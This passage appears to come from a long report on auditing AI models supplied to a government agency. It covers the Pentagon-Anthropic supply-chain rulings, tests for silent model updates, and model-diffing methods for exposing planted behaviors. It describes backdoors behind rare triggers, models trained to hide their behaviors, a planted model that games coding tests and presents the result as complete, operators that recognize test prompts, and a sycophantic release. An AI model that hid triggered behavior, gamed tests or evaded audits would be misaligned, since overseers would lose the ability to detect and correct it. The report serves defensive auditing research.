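Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had read the statute too broadly. The statute covers anyone who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority took "manipulate" broadly and held that the definition depends on what a company does, whatever its motive. It had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions. Henderson read the word alongside "sabotage" and the other terms, and concluded that it means subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not intend the law to reach a contractor that honestly and openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

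Her distinction between open and deceptive acts is also useful outside the courtroom, because the two call for different checks. If a developer announces that its model will refuse certain tasks, testers can try those tasks. A refusal to plan any drone strike would probably show up on the first afternoon of testing. But testers do not know what to ask for when the developer has hidden a manipulation.

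The majority's reading could also make hidden restrictions more common. If a company that publishes its restrictions risks exclusion, other companies have a reason to say less about theirs, and their customers would then know less about the models they run. There is no sign yet that any developer has reacted this way.

The Pentagon's side has a serious argument too. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. His *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) criticizes Judge Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. If a model refuses an officer's request in the middle of an operation, the officer loses the tool at the worst moment, and the developer's honesty about its principles is little comfort. A military has good reason to want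 a model it can count on, and to change suppliers if it can't get one.

### Two laws with different tests

One court set aside the label "supply chain risk" and the other upheld it, but the rulings don't necessarily contradict each other. The courts reviewed separate designations, made under two statutes that define the term differently.

| | District court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
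|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party may do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Does the law cover restrictions that the supplier states openly? | No | Yes, according to the majority; no, according to Henderson |
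| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The courts disagree more about free speech. Judge Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive for the government's actions against it. The appeals majority held that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

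Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to use Claude. Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move Claude out of its systems. Both sides accepted that a host has the right to refuse a model, but they disagreed over whether the government could also attach a damaging label to the developer and exclude it from other companies' defense work.

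The appeals ruling may not last. On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its main complaint, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), is that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. Kevin Frazier objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to different threats. The court had not decided on the request by November 20, when Samuel Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant it. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

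### Would the tests have caught a poisoned model?

If the Pentagon's tests reliably detect manipulated models, the Pentagon can accept new models from a developer it distrusts and reject the manipulated ones. If the tests are unreliable, control over deployment protects the Pentagon much less, because it could examine a manipulated model and then approve and deploy it. On security grounds, Anthropic's position therefore holds only if the tests work, while the government's depends on a real chance that they will fail.

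Neither court measured this, and the law did not require them to. Judge Lin found that the government had no concrete basis for suspecting sabotage, while the appeals majority found that the Pentagon had enough support for its conclusion that Claude posed a risk. Both laws also require the Secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Stricter testing of each new model seems an obvious alternative, but Judge Lin found that the Pentagon's record contained no discussion of any less intrusive measure, and the appeals majority was satisfied with the clean break.

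The government's argument was mostly about opacity. At the appeals hearing in May, Judge Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In July, government lawyers told Judge Lin that AI models are so "staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon has limited ability to evaluate them (Fortune, 2026). They have a point, but the Pentagon intends to buy another company's model, and if opacity makes tests of Claude inadequate, the same will be true of the replacement.

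Anthropic's side also has a weakness, which is that tests imitating the Pentagon's ordinary work are good at finding only the faults that appear in ordinary work. A capable saboteur would hide the fault behind a trigger that such work seldom contains, as Bulut did with the redirected web address. Judge Lin found that the government had not shown the tests to be inadequate. That is a fair way to decide a lawsuit, but a security team cannot approve a model just because nobody has shown its tests to be inadequate.

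An experiment could supply some of the missing evidence. A trusted laboratory could take copies of a model, plant a known manipulation in half of them, and give them all to the Pentagon's usual testers with the usual deadline. It would count how many manipulated copies the testers caught and how many clean ones they wrongly rejected. It would have to report results for open refusals and triggered behavior separately, because the testers could do well on average while missing every case of triggered behavior.

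Even with a good result, the testers would still have to judge the developer. If they catch 90% of manipulated versions, a single attempt has a one in ten chance of succeeding. A company that depends on its reputation would be foolish to accept those odds, because a discovered backdoor could ruin it. A foreign state that had forced the company to cooperate might accept them readily, since the company would suffer most of the damage if the backdoor were found.

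## How can anyone tell that the model has changed?

Testers' findings about a model apply only to the version they tested, so somebody has to check that this version is still in use. A host that holds the weights file can do so in minutes by comparing the file's hash with the one on record. But that check misses faults in the software around the model, such as the bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure that made Claude's answers worse in 2025. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that those bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

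Many people who rely on a model can't hash its file because they see only its answers. They include customers of a developer that runs its own model, and customers of a hosting company who want to know whether it runs the model it advertises. A host with sealed weights can use attestation if the signed report covers the decrypted weights. Otherwise, the host also has to judge by the answers.

### Comparing two sets of answers

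An unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt, because it normally picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. The probabilities behind each choice also vary slightly, because a server processes many requests together and the mix affects the arithmetic. A tester therefore needs many answers from each version and a way to decide whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

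The tester usually starts with the null hypothesis that both sets come from the same distribution. The tester then calculates a test statistic, a single number that grows as the sets diverge, and a p-value, the probability of a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. Rejecting the null hypothesis whenever the p-value is below 5% gives a false alarm rate of 5%.

Suppose a customer asks a model 100 times in March to choose red, blue or green, and gets 50 reds, 30 blues and 20 greens. In April the counts are 35, 35 and 30. If nothing has changed, the best estimate for either month is the average of the two, which is 42.5, 32.5 and 25. Pearson's chi-squared statistic squares each count's distance from the estimate, divides by the estimate, and adds up the results for both months:

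2 × (7.5²/42.5 + 2.5²/32.5 + 5²/25) ≈ 5.03

An unchanged model would produce a statistic at least this large about 8% of the time, so the customer cannot reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. With 200 requests a month and the same proportions, the statistic would double to 10.06 and the p-value would fall to 0.7%, so a test that finds no change may have used too few requests to detect one.

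### Checking a reseller

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this statistic to check relays, which resell access to many companies' models. A relay can save money by quietly sending requests to a cheaper model. The audit uses five prompts, each with a short list of items, such as letters, numbers or colors, for the model to choose from. Models tend to pick some items more often than others, and these items differ from one model to the next. The auditor collects 1,000 answers per prompt from a trusted source, usually the developer's own service, and later compares them with 50 per prompt from the relay.

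Each prompt gives its own p-value, and the audit combines the five as follows:

T = average of tan[π(½ − pⱼ)], and combined p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

A prompt with a p-value of 0.5 contributes nothing to the average T, while one with a p-value of 0.001 contributes about 318. If four prompts have p-values of 0.5 and a fifth has a p-value of 0.001, T is about 318/5, or 64, and the combined p-value is 0.005. One revealing prompt is therefore enough, so the test can still detect a relay that recognizes some of the prompts and sends only those to the real model.

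Miao and colleagues tested all 240 pairs in which one of 16 models stood in for another. The audit clearly distinguished the substitutes from the real models, even within one company's product line. For the four models they studied more closely, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct with 250 requests. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, and the reusable reference answers cost at most 96 cents.

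Honest relays can fail the audit too. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same but changed its settings, including the temperature and the system prompt (a standing instruction that a service places before the user's text). When they told DeepSeek's model to answer directly or in lowercase, it passed at most 1% of the audits, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% after minor changes. A rejection is therefore a good reason to ask the relay what it is doing, but not enough to accuse it of fraud.

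Other researchers have looked for signals that settings affect less. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines which tools a model chooses, because hidden system prompts can change its text so much that an honest service appears to have swapped models. *CertClaim* (2026) objects that a new system prompt may also change the choice of tools.

*API-TAIL* (2026) allows for honest variation by testing the null hypothesis that the answers came from the advertised model under some legitimate combination of settings. The auditor needs that model's weights to calculate how surprising each answer would be if the model had written it. A change of settings usually shifts the whole batch of answers, so the method first finds the temperature that best fits the batch. It then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations more surprising than expected.

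With 200 requests costing less than 16 cents, this method kept false alarms at or below 6.9% on 26 honest services. When a cheaper model answered a tenth of the requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials. Two older tests, held to the same standard on short answers, never detected it. But in one trial, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model running on its developer's own platform, the new method missed it every time. That failure is worrying for a host, which has to tell apart successive releases from one developer.

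### Testing every day without constant false alarms

A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run every hour, produces more than one false alarm a day on average. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2025) solve this problem with a test that a user can check after every prompt. Their test checks only whether one chosen behavior has changed by more than the user is willing to tolerate.

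The user first needs a scoring function, a program that rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. Both versions answer the same prompts, and the null hypothesis is

D(P_old, P_new) ≤ ε

where P_old and P_new are the distributions of the scores, D is the distance between them, and ε is the tolerance. If ε is zero, any change in the scores counts.

The test works like a bettor who starts with $1. A small neural network, φ, learns from earlier scores how the two versions differ and bets on the next pair. Each pair of scores, b from the old version and b′ from the new one, multiplies the bettor's money by

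(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

If the behavior has stayed within the tolerance, no betting strategy makes money on average, so the probability of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The user therefore declares a change at $20. This limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% over the entire series of prompts, no matter how often the user looks or when the test stops.

The tolerance makes winning harder. If the bets would earn 10% on every prompt with no tolerance, the money would pass $20 after 32 prompts. With ε at 0.076, the highest value Richter and colleagues tried, the same bets would take 156 prompts. If the bets would earn only 7% with no tolerance, the bettor would lose money on every prompt at that ε and never reach $20.

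In the main experiment, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training and saved each one at ten stages. With ε at zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the smallest changes almost 80% of the time, with a false alarm rate below 5%. In a translation trial, it distinguished two quite different models in nearly every run after 100 prompts.

Richter and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on five sets of tasks unrelated to toxicity, and its toxicity rose each time. One version, trained to describe code, spot stereotypes and alter sentences, became more toxic than a model deliberately trained to refuse less. A host that tests only the behavior an update is meant to change would miss side effects like this. To catch them, the host has to think of toxicity beforehand and have a way to score it. Richter and colleagues say their test is not designed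 to detect isolated changes such as backdoors.

### Detecting a change from one token

A much more sensitive test ignores what the answer means. Before choosing a token, a model calculates a probability for every candidate, and some services will report the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token back, and record these log probabilities. They repeat this several times for each version and average the results for each candidate token. The test statistic is the average gap between the two versions:

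S = (1/n) × Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here n is the number of candidate tokens, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the two versions. To get a p-value, the tester randomly shuffles all the recordings into two groups, recalculates S, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as it was for the original groups.

A prompt of one arbitrary letter is enough because fine-tuning usually alters all of a model's weights, which slightly changes the numbers it produces even for unrelated prompts. Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered copies of five small models by fine-tuning them, adding noise or deleting weights. With ten one-token answers from each version, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning on a single example. An altered copy scored higher than an unaltered one in 91.5% of comparisons, compared with 50% for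 guessing. A test based on algebra questions reached 87.8%, and an older comparison of full answers reached 67%. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, against $332 for the algebra test and $146 for the comparison of full answers.

Changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added numbers, were hard to detect with any of the methods. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step did. Log probabilities are also often unavailable. On OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, only 23% of the endpoints (addresses where a company offers a particular model) that responded returned them.

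The newer paper by Chauvin and colleagues avoids this problem by using prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely answer. At the lowest temperature, a model nearly always picks the most likely token, so a small change in the weights can change the answer when two tokens are nearly tied, but not when one is far ahead. The tester finds such prompts by sending random ones three times each and keeping any that get more than one answer. For most commercial services, this takes fewer than 1,500 requests. The method is about as accurate as log probability tracking and costs a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest test that uses only text.

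| Test | What the tester needs | Changes it detected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Answers from the relay and a trusted source | One model replacing another | 0.3 to 4.8 cents for 250 requests |
| *API-TAIL* | Answers, plus the advertised model's weights | A cheaper model answering 10% of requests | Under 16 cents for 200 requests, plus a few minutes on a graphics chip |
| Richter and colleagues | Answers from both versions and a scoring function | Partial loss of safety training | 100 to 2,000 prompts |
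| Chauvin and colleagues, log probabilities | Log probabilities of one token | One step of fine-tuning | 14 cents a year for hourly checks |
| Chauvin and colleagues, near-ties | One-token answers | Small changes to the weights | A thirtieth of the next cheapest text-only test |

### When the operator wants to cheat

These tests work only if the operator treats them like any other request. An operator that recognized the letter "x" as a test could keep the old model just to answer it. *DiFR* (2025) proposes instead that a tester who has the weights rerun some of the requests and compare the results. The simplest version, at temperature zero, is easy to cheat because the operator can run the proper model at that setting and a worse one at all others. Rerunning requests also doesn't help outsiders when the weights are secret.

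*FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to identify models whose weights are secret by attaching a mathematical proof to an answer. Anyone could use an ordinary processor to check that the answer came from a configuration the company had committed to in advance, including any hidden prompts. The proof would not reveal the model's weights or even its number of layers. Like attestation, it would show which model was used but not whether that model is trustworthy.

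An agency with sealed weights can detect changes more easily than an ordinary customer can. It can keep the settings constant, require log probabilities in the contract, and send tests without the developer seeing them. The software inside the protected environment might still recognize a prompt that arrives every hour as a test, so the agency should also use prompts that look like its programmers' normal requests.

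### What developers disclose

Customers would need fewer of these tests if developers announced their changes. Abraham and Bucknall call an undisclosed change in a service's behavior a silent update. Their August 2026 scorecard measures how well companies document what they run. The nine developers averaged 44% of the available points. OpenAI scored highest, at 62%, and Meta lowest, at 22%. One person did the scoring, and the co-author then checked the evidence.

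Seven of these nine developers publish safety figures, and all nine offer model names with dates or version numbers. But only Anthropic named a fixed snapshot in its safety results that customers can also use, and some of its figures on dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 describes "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not specify which snapshot OpenAI tested. Programmers can request one called gpt-5-2025-08-07. Even a customer who knows the right name has to take the developer's word that this model is answering, because none of the nine lets an outsider verify it.

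The seven hosting companies also make their own changes. Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service does not have. Hosts can also save money by storing weights with fewer digits, which may alter the answers. Only Together AI discloses the precision it uses for each model.

Outside testing could fill some of these gaps, but six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it. Even Cohere, which earned the highest percentage on the scorecard, prohibits benchmarking in its terms. A customer who wants to run the tests described above should therefore get permission in the contract.

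### Audits that expire

Silent updates become a legal problem when somebody relies on an old test. New York City requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, and the result counts for up to a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examined whether such results stay accurate that long. Facchini had language models act as investors and decide how much money to give a startup, varying the founder's name and university but keeping the pitch the same. He ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in all.

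After a year, only one of the four original models, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, was still available under the same name. It still favored founders from elite universities, but the effect had shrunk by about a fifth. An advantage for founders with French names had disappeared. Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini measured had changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), but no single change passed the strictest test. Most of the changes were much larger than the differences between two runs five weeks apart.

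This is reasonable evidence that something changed, but it doesn't show what. OpenAI may have altered the software around the same weights, and it acknowledges that changes to its infrastructure can affect answers. Facchini did not record which model name the service returned in 2025, so we can identify the first model only from the code that sent the requests. Chauvin and colleagues found no changes at the 19 OpenAI endpoints they monitored in 2025, but they had set their alarm to ignore small shifts, and most of the year Facchini studied came after their monitoring.

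The other three models had successors, and auditing the old model was a poor way to predict how the new one would behave. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and, when it funded them, gave them about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had nearly disappeared.

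Customers may get little warning of such changes. Facchini found notice periods ranging from none to six months, and no contract guaranteed a stable model. OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months and gave three, although OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. It announced this in its changelog, but a customer who read only the model's answers would not have known.

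Facchini's theory of expiring audits excludes organizations that run the weights themselves, because they decide when the model changes. The agency with the coding assistant can therefore rely on an audit as long as it keeps the same snapshot and settings. If it installs an update every month, it will need a new audit every month, or at least a reason to think the old one still applies.

### An alarm without an explanation

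Over more than four months of hourly checks on 189 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues recorded 37 suspected changes. When they asked several companies what had happened, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. In one case the tokens had changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which probably meant a superficial change to the tokenizer. The other suspected changes could have come from new weights, new chips or a different software version, which the method cannot distinguish. Chauvin and colleagues recommend it as a cheap first check that prompts a closer investigation.

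Abraham and Bucknall would require a full new safety evaluation after a large shift in capability or in refusals, but only updated documentation after a smaller drift in behavior. They offer their thresholds only as illustrations, so somebody still has to decide how much drift is too much.

The agency already knows that every monthly delivery is a new model. A very sensitive test would raise an alarm each time, whether the developer had fixed a bug or planted a backdoor. A test with enough tolerance to pass ordinary updates would also pass a backdoor that affects one request in a million, because such a backdoor barely changes any average.

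## How can the host find out what an update changed?

To judge an update, the agency's reviewers need a description of the differences, in words, that they can check against the developer's brief.

### What benchmarks miss

Developers usually compare versions with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to score a model. If the new coding assistant solves 74% of a benchmark's programming problems and the old one solved 70%, that difference is useful to the agency, but a benchmark can reveal only the kinds of changes its designers thought to test for.

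On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began withdrawing the update three days later. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, in the newsletter The Batch, reports that OpenAI's evaluations before release had missed the problem. The company had told testers to focus on tone and style but had given them no explicit instructions about sycophancy. Some testers felt the model was slightly "off", but users had rated it well in trials, so OpenAI released it.

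OpenAI had trained this model itself and had good reason to look for faults. The agency is in a worse position because the developer may have hidden the change the agency is trying to find.

### A behavioral diff of one update

In a behavioral diff, the host first collects answers from both versions, then uses them to decide what to measure. The procedure below follows *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026). Suppose the June version of the coding assistant comes with a brief in which the developer promises shorter explanations and support for a new database library.

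1. The agency draws 1,500 requests at random from its logs and has both versions answer them. It sets 500 of the requests aside.
2. A separate language model reads the other 1,000 requests with both answers and lists the differences, such as "Version B explains less".
3. Software groups similar remarks together. Kempf and colleagues discard a group if fewer than 65% of its remarks point to the same version.
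4. The language model turns each remaining group into a proposal that new answers could contradict, such as "The new version gives shorter explanations".
5. A judge, also a language model, reads the 500 reserved requests with both answers, without knowing which version wrote which. For each proposal, it picks the answer that fits better or replies that neither does.

Two numbers then describe each proposal:

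frequency = requests where the judge picked an answer / all requests

accuracy = picks that agree with the proposal / all picks

The agency might get these results:

| Proposed difference in the new version | Judge picked an answer | Picks that agree | Frequency | Accuracy | In the brief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives shorter explanations | 410 | 390 | 82% | 95% | Yes |
| Uses the new database library | 45 | 44 | 9% | 98% | Yes |
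| Names variables more clearly | 300 | 156 | 60% | 52% | No |
| Continues after an error instead of stopping | 60 | 51 | 12% | 85% | No |
| Turns off certificate checks when connecting to a server | 6 | 6 | 1.2% | 100% | No |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the agency can drop the proposal about variable names. The change in error handling deserves a closer look, because a program that continues after an error may ignore a failed security check. The last difference is the most serious. Certificate checks confirm that a program has reached the right server, and without them an attacker can impersonate that server.

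Ranking matters because reviewers will start at the top of the list. Combining frequency and accuracy into a single score, frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1), would give the variable names 0.024 and the certificate checks only 0.012, so a difference whose accuracy is close to chance would rank above a security hole. Kempf and colleagues therefore keep the two numbers separate. They also have three language models rate how interesting each difference would be if it were true. The agency could instead start the list with the differences that the brief does not cover, in order of the damage they could do.

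Six correct picks out of six could still be luck, because random guessing would get them all right once in 64 attempts and the agency may be testing dozens of proposals. A reviewer should write, say, 200 new requests that involve connecting to a server. If the old version turns off the checks in two of them and the new version does so in 38, the agency has a finding to raise with the developer.

The agency should use another company's model for the reading and judging, because the developer it distrusts could train its own model to overlook the changes.

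### Two ways of proposing differences

Kempf and colleagues compared this procedure with one that uses a sparse autoencoder to propose the differences. A language model computes thousands of intermediate numbers for every token it processes, and a person can make little sense of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite these numbers as a long list of "features", nearly all of which are zero for any given token. Many features correspond to something recognizable, such as the syntax of a table or a mention of financial risk.

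The sparse autoencoder can work on a different model from the one under review. Kempf and colleagues gave both versions' answers to a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and counted how often each feature was active for each version. The features whose counts differed most between versions became proposals. Like the first method, this one needs only text.

One trial compared an ordinary model with a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both the language model and the sparse autoencoder revealed that the copy gave harmful advice. The language model's description of this change applied to only 3.4% of the held-out prompts but was right in every case where it applied. The language model also detected that the copy's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496, which the sparse autoencoder missed.

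Kempf and colleagues then compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found changes that Google had not documented, including a rise in the share of answers with tables from 0.7% to 13.9%. The language model described the newer release as one that "uses tables", whereas the sparse autoencoder detected more pipe and hyphen characters, which are used to draw tables. Overall, the two methods were about equally accurate. A reviewer would find the language model's descriptions easier to use, but the character-level ones could help with code, where a single symbol can matter.

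Both methods failed on a version of the Gemma model trained to assume its user is a woman. They detected real side effects of the training, shorter answers and more repetition, but not the assumption. The assumption appeared when Kempf and colleagues asked questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?", but only 57 of their 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing it. Even on those 57, the original and altered models each assumed the user was a woman in fewer than 7% of answers. A larger check with 513 selected prompts also found no significant difference between the two models.

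### Agents that choose their own prompts

A person who suspected that the wedding question would reveal a difference would ask it. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a "diffing agent" that can follow up a suspicion like this. The agent is a language model that writes prompts, reads both versions' answers, and decides what to ask next, for at most ten rounds. It is told to assume that the versions are identical until it has strong evidence of a difference, and to report no difference if its ideas fail. They ran it from 50 different starting points for each pair of models.

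The agent found differences that few people would think to put in a benchmark. When asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always made the hero a man and often named him Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the hero's gender and name. Gemini 2.5 Pro, unlike Gemini 3 Pro, often added a suicide helpline when it refused to explain how to make a weapon.

To check the diffing agent against known answers, the researchers gave one copy of a model a hidden instruction that applied only under a certain condition. In one trial, the copy changed its indentation of Python code whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. The diffing agent noticed the new indentation but not its connection to animals. An agent that saw only the altered copy missed both and reported that the copy's stories reused the same few names. In general, the diffing agent was better at finding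 what had changed than at finding what triggered the change. Its findings can still help a reviewer, because an unexplained change in the code is a good reason to investigate further.

Google DeepMind also tried the agent on the Gemma model that assumes its user is a woman. The agent reported that the altered model wrote shorter answers, left its code unformatted, and no longer identified itself as an AI when safety was at stake. The researchers confirmed several of these findings, but the agent never found the planted assumption.

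The researchers blame the altered model more than the agent. They argue that fine-tuning it had caused other changes, some more noticeable than the intended one, and that many models with planted behaviors are slightly damaged in similar ways. That is a fair defense of the agent, which was asked to find differences and found some. But the agency would face the same problem, because a real update also contains many changes that are easier to notice than a planted one.

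### 56 models with planted behaviors

Researchers need many altered models to find out which tools work. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56, based on Llama 3.3 70B. They cover 14 behaviors, each planted in four different ways. Some of these behaviors would worry a public agency. For example, one model subtly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions. When another cannot solve a programming problem, it writes code that passes the known tests and presents it as a complete solution.

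Sheshadri and colleagues trained half of the models on conversations that demonstrate the behavior and the other half on invented documents that describe it. They then trained all the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method.

An investigating agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior, succeeding if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool uses another language model to write many text openings, which the model under investigation continues outside its usual chat format. On average, the agent succeeded with 51.3% of the easiest group, which had learned from documents and received the milder training against confessing. It succeeded with 22.2% of the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training.

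Tools that look inside the model did worse than the best text-only tools. In the model that cheats on tests, sparse autoencoders pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong clue, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and never found the cheating. An agency that can read a model's weights will therefore also need people or agents who know how to use them.

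### Isolating the main direction of a weight change

These internal tools examined one model at a time. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, instead compared the AuditBench models with a reference. One of its two new methods, SVD rank truncation, needs the weights of both the model and the reference.

A model's weights form large tables of numbers, or matrices. Subtracting an old matrix from the new one gives the weight diff, ΔW. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard technique in linear algebra, splits it into a sum of simple changes, starting with the strongest:

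ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term responds to one pattern in the matrix's input, v, and pushes the output in one direction, u, with strength σ. If the strengths are 10, 3 and 1, the first term accounts for 100/110, or 91%, of the total squared size of the change. The method adds only this first term to the old weights:

W_test = W_old + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ

The auditor then questions the resulting model. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a fuller account of the method, offers what it calls a speculative explanation of why this might work. The AuditBench models learned a behavior and then learned to hide it. If the strongest term contains the behavior and the weaker ones contain the hiding, dropping the weaker terms leaves a model that still has the behavior and will admit it.

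The experiment used 15 prompts that invited each model to admit to odd habits. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses, and again one correct guess counted as success. The method succeeded with 85% to 98% of the models trained on documents, but only 18% to 38% of those trained on conversations. One likely reason is that documents teach a model to describe its behavior as well as perform it. Before the training against confessing, 59% of responses from the document-trained models contained a confession, compared with 10.5% from the conversation-trained models. This gap is a serious weakness because a hostile developer could train on examples of sabotage and leave out any text that describes it.

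*Watch the Weights* (2025) had already used the main directions of a weight diff to monitor models in use. The monitor raises an alarm when a request strongly activates one of these directions. It stopped up to 100% of attacks on backdoored models, with a false alarm rate below 1.2%. A 1% rate would mean 100,000 false alarms a day for the agency.

### Amplifying differences in token scores

The other method in the ICML study, adversarial decoding, doesn't require the models' weights. Training can make a bad choice of token somewhat more likely but still too rare to appear in a test. Adversarial decoding makes such choices visible by exaggerating the difference between two models' logits, the scores from which a model calculates the probabilities of candidate tokens.

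Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* gives a simple formula for this kind of amplification:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

Suppose the coding assistant must choose between "verify=True", which keeps a certificate check, and "verify=False", which turns it off. The old version scores them 8 and 0, and the new version scores them 8 and 2. The probability of the unsafe choice rises from 0.03% to 0.25%, so a reviewer would need about 400 samples to see it once. With α at 3, both options score 8, and the unsafe choice appears half the time.

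Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested its formula on a small model that it had fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked about an unrelated problem with a husband, the model gave a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts without amplification and once in 30 with it. Amplified answers thus greatly exaggerate how common a behavior is, so the agency has to measure the frequency again with ordinary answers. If α is too large, the text stops making sense.

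In the ICML study, adversarial decoding performed as well as SVD rank truncation. Adversarial decoding also works without the earlier version, by using a model with a safety prompt as the reference. That would help with a developer's first delivery, when the agency has no older snapshot to compare it with.

AuditBench cannot show how often either method raises a false alarm, because all 56 models have a planted behavior. The scoring is also generous, since there is no penalty for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. The agency would have to investigate all ten guesses, and for a clean update all ten would be wrong.

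*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) does report both kinds of error for a different auditing agent. Over more than 1,400 audits of eight kinds of attack and five harmless models, the agent detected 56.2% of malicious fine-tuning with a false alarm rate of 1%. At one update a month, that would mean a false alarm about every eight years, which is easily tolerable, but missing 44% of attacks is a much worse problem. The training data was also available for inspection, because the setting was a company checking the fine-tuning it does for customers, whereas the agency's developer does not share its data.

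### What each method needs

Token scores can also reveal what an update was about. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs both versions on ordinary web text and counts which tokens appear most often among the largest score increases from the old version to the new. A model that has learned about baking cakes, for example, may give "cake" a higher score even in unrelated text. On models with many planted biases, the method found words related to about a third of the biases without any targeted questions.

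Readable weights also allow the agency to experiment on a copy. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains between 3% and 25% of a model's weights on a suspected behavior. A model that already has the behavior in hidden form then shows it more strongly than one that does not. The technique distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary model Qwen3-14B. It requires the auditor to already suspect a particular behavior. If the auditor trains too many of the weights, any model learns the behavior and the difference disappears.

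| Method | What the agency needs | What it found in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model diff (Kempf and colleagues) | Text | Harmful advice, shorter answers, more tables |
| Sparse-autoencoder diff (Kempf and colleagues) | Text, and a separate model to read it | Harmful advice, changes in symbols and wording |
| Diffing agent (Google DeepMind) | Text | Unexpected habits, some of them conditional |
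| Diff Mining (Kocher and colleagues) | Token scores from both versions | Subjects of the new training, about a third of many planted biases |
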